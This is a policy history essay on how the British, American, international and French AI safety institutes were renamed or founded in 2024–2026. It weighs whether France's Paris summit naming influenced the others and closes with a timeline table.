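The clearest change was the new team, which would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI, including its use to make images of child sexual abuse. The government also said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start.

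Kyle (2025) wrote on 24 February to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, that other programmes in his department dealt with bias and that the change matched what the public expected of such an institute. He had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models wherever they came from, "open or closed". This widened the scope of its testing, at least formally, and he may have had DeepSeek's open models in mind.

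He then turned to loss of control, which the Paris agenda had left out. Citing the International AI Safety Report by its full title, he warned that risks might come not only from malicious users but "from the models themselves", and that Britain must not ignore them. He was still asking the institute to consider this risk, the one most closely associated with the word "safety", ten days after he had taken that word out of its name.

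Critics saw a turn towards the military. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) pointed to the partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, and warned that weaknesses in frontier models could threaten national security if governments rely on the models. That is a reasonable worry about using the models, but the partnership was about assessing them. Kyle also said the collaboration would continue, so the renaming may have publicised these ties more than it created them.

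### The American institute becomes a centre

The United States went further on 3 June 2025, when the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he said that officials had long used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators.

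Testing remained one of CAISI's tasks. It would make voluntary agreements with AI developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might endanger national security. Like the old institute, it would be part of NIST, the government's standards agency. The department gave no figures for staff or budget.

CAISI's other tasks had more to do with competition. It was to be the industry's main contact in the government, compare American AI with that of rival countries, and search foreign systems for backdoors. It was also to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments, a task that makes it partly an advocate for the companies whose products it tests.

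The evaluations were to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. This focus has the same weakness as Bouverot's argument that there was no evidence of loss of control. It tends to neglect dangers that only future models might pose, because those dangers cannot yet be demonstrated.

Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described the new name as a further sign that the Trump administration put innovation first. MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, emphasised that the institute's "core mission" would continue, and credited support from both parties. The list of tasks supports both accounts, since the government kept the tests and gave the testers an additional role.

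### The network changes its title

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes still used "safety" in its name when it first met in San Francisco in November 2024, after Trump had won the election and six months after the name "AI Action Summit" appeared in print. According to its mission statement, its members, including France, aimed to "advance AI safety" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). NIST described the meeting as a step "on the road to the AI Action Summit", so American officials apparently saw no conflict between the two names. Members had already jointly tested AI models and announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content.

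The new name came out of a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that the group was now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It attributed the change to "evolving priorities" and the need for the science of testing to keep up with the technology. Britain became the network's coordinator. The ten members were the same as at the start: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The announcement uses the word "safety" only in the network's old name.

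The network's official reason for dropping "safety" from its name is vague. A simpler explanation is that "network of AI safety institutes" no longer described its two best-known members. Britain and the United States had founded the first two safety institutes, but by December neither had one under that name. The American government would probably also have been uncomfortable with the old title. MLex's *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* treated the change as one in a series.

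Work on testing has continued under the new title. The British AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* reported that the members had since met in Seoul and produced a document on best practice. A shared evaluation method is less visible than a test of a particular model, but it is close to the technical standards that Bouverot asked for in 2024.

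### France's own institute

France founded its own institute, the *Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (INESIA), while preparing to host a summit without "safety" in the title. Clara Chappaz inaugurated it on 31 January 2025, ten days before the summit, according to LNE (2025), the national testing laboratory. INESIA's four members are LNE, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, and PEReN, a government unit that advises regulators on digital technology. France's defence and national security secretariat and the economy ministry's department for enterprise jointly steer the institute.

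LNE's English version of INESIA's name translates *sécurité*, which can mean safety or security, as "Security". By that translation, France chose the word two weeks before Britain did. But INESIA's mandate covers both. ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA* lists studying how advanced AI behaves, developing ways to test it, helping to apply regulation and limiting large-scale risks. Most of this resembles the British institute's work before it was renamed.

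Some claims about INESIA were too generous. In the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle's *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), the French government called it a first in Europe, although Britain's institute was more than a year older. LNE wrote that INESIA's creation brought France into the international network, but France had helped to launch that network in November, before it built the institute. ActuIA's *After ChatGPT SNIA review as of December 7 2024* (2024) had even argued that France must already have a safety institute because it belonged to the network.

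On 7 December 2026, INESIA presented its work testing whether models can contribute to cyberattacks, how AI agents behave, what models reveal about dangerous biology and chemistry, and how they respond to competing narratives in public debate. ANSSI, Inria and PEReN published a technical report on the cybersecurity evaluations. For 2027, INESIA plans closer technical cooperation with its foreign counterparts, which ANSSI still calls "AISI", although most of the names the abbreviation stood for have changed.

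By then, AI safety had regained some political standing in France. In September Inria launched a €13.5 million programme to evaluate the safety and reliability of AI, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026). The amount is close to the €15 million that Bouverot's commission had requested for a system to evaluate models. Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) reported that Macron had invited researchers and industrialists to the Élysée on 9 November to discuss *sécurité*. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) described this interest in safety as an attempt to gain influence in a field where France could still compete, since it was far behind the United States and China in building models. Macron, who had sought a place for France through investment in 2025, was now also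 seeking one through safety.

The International AI Safety Report kept its English title. A likely reason is that Bengio's group writes it, so its name does not change with each new host or minister. The report's subject has also stayed the same, while the summits took on new subjects.

### Did the others follow France?

| Date | Body | What happened to the name |
|---|---|---|
| April and May 2024 | Summit series | Seoul leaves out "safety"; "AI Action Summit" appears in print |
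| November 2024 | International network | Starts with "Safety" in its title |
| January 2025 | French institute | Starts with *sécurité* in its title |
| February 2025 | British institute | "Safety" becomes "Security" |
| June 2025 | American institute | "Safety Institute" becomes "Center for AI Standards and Innovation" |
| December 2025 | International network | "AI Safety Institutes" becomes "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science" |
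| February 2026 | International AI Safety Report | New edition keeps "Safety" |

The French name preceded the British renaming by nine months, so imitation is possible, but the timing does not prove it, and the Seoul summit had already left "safety" out of its name. None of the three announcements credits France, and no one adopted the word "action". The British announcement mentions the Paris summit only as an event that had just ended. The launch of the network is the best evidence against imitation, because France and nine other members chose "safety" half a year after the French alternative became public. The Paris summit may still have made the word easier to drop by showing that a host could fill the Grand Palais without it, but no official has said so.

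Industrial competition explains more of these decisions than the change of American administration does. The change of administration led directly to the American renaming, which Lutnick made "under the direction of President Trump", but the Paris name was chosen before Trump's election victory. Industrial competition was a factor over a longer period, and its language appears in all these decisions. British officials wanted to "unleash growth", the Americans put "innovation" in the title, and the network's announcement linked trust to the adoption of AI.

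Britain is the hardest case to classify. Its decision to exclude bias and freedom of speech came three days after Vance attacked "ideological bias" and censorship, and may have been meant partly to reassure Washington. Some observers suspected the same motive when Britain, like the United States, refused to sign the Paris statement. But the minister also warned parliament about models that might become dangerous by themselves, which was unnecessary if the only aim was to please Vance.

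"Safety" had also come to cover so many subjects that each government could drop the word because of the one it liked least. French organisers disliked the association with extreme risks, so they left loss of control out of the programme but kept discrimination. Kyle kept the extreme risks and dropped discrimination, while Lutnick objected to regulation and censorship. Competition probably made the word less attractive everywhere, and national priorities determined what replaced it. The network is the only case where earlier renamings, those in London and Washington, probably led to a later one.
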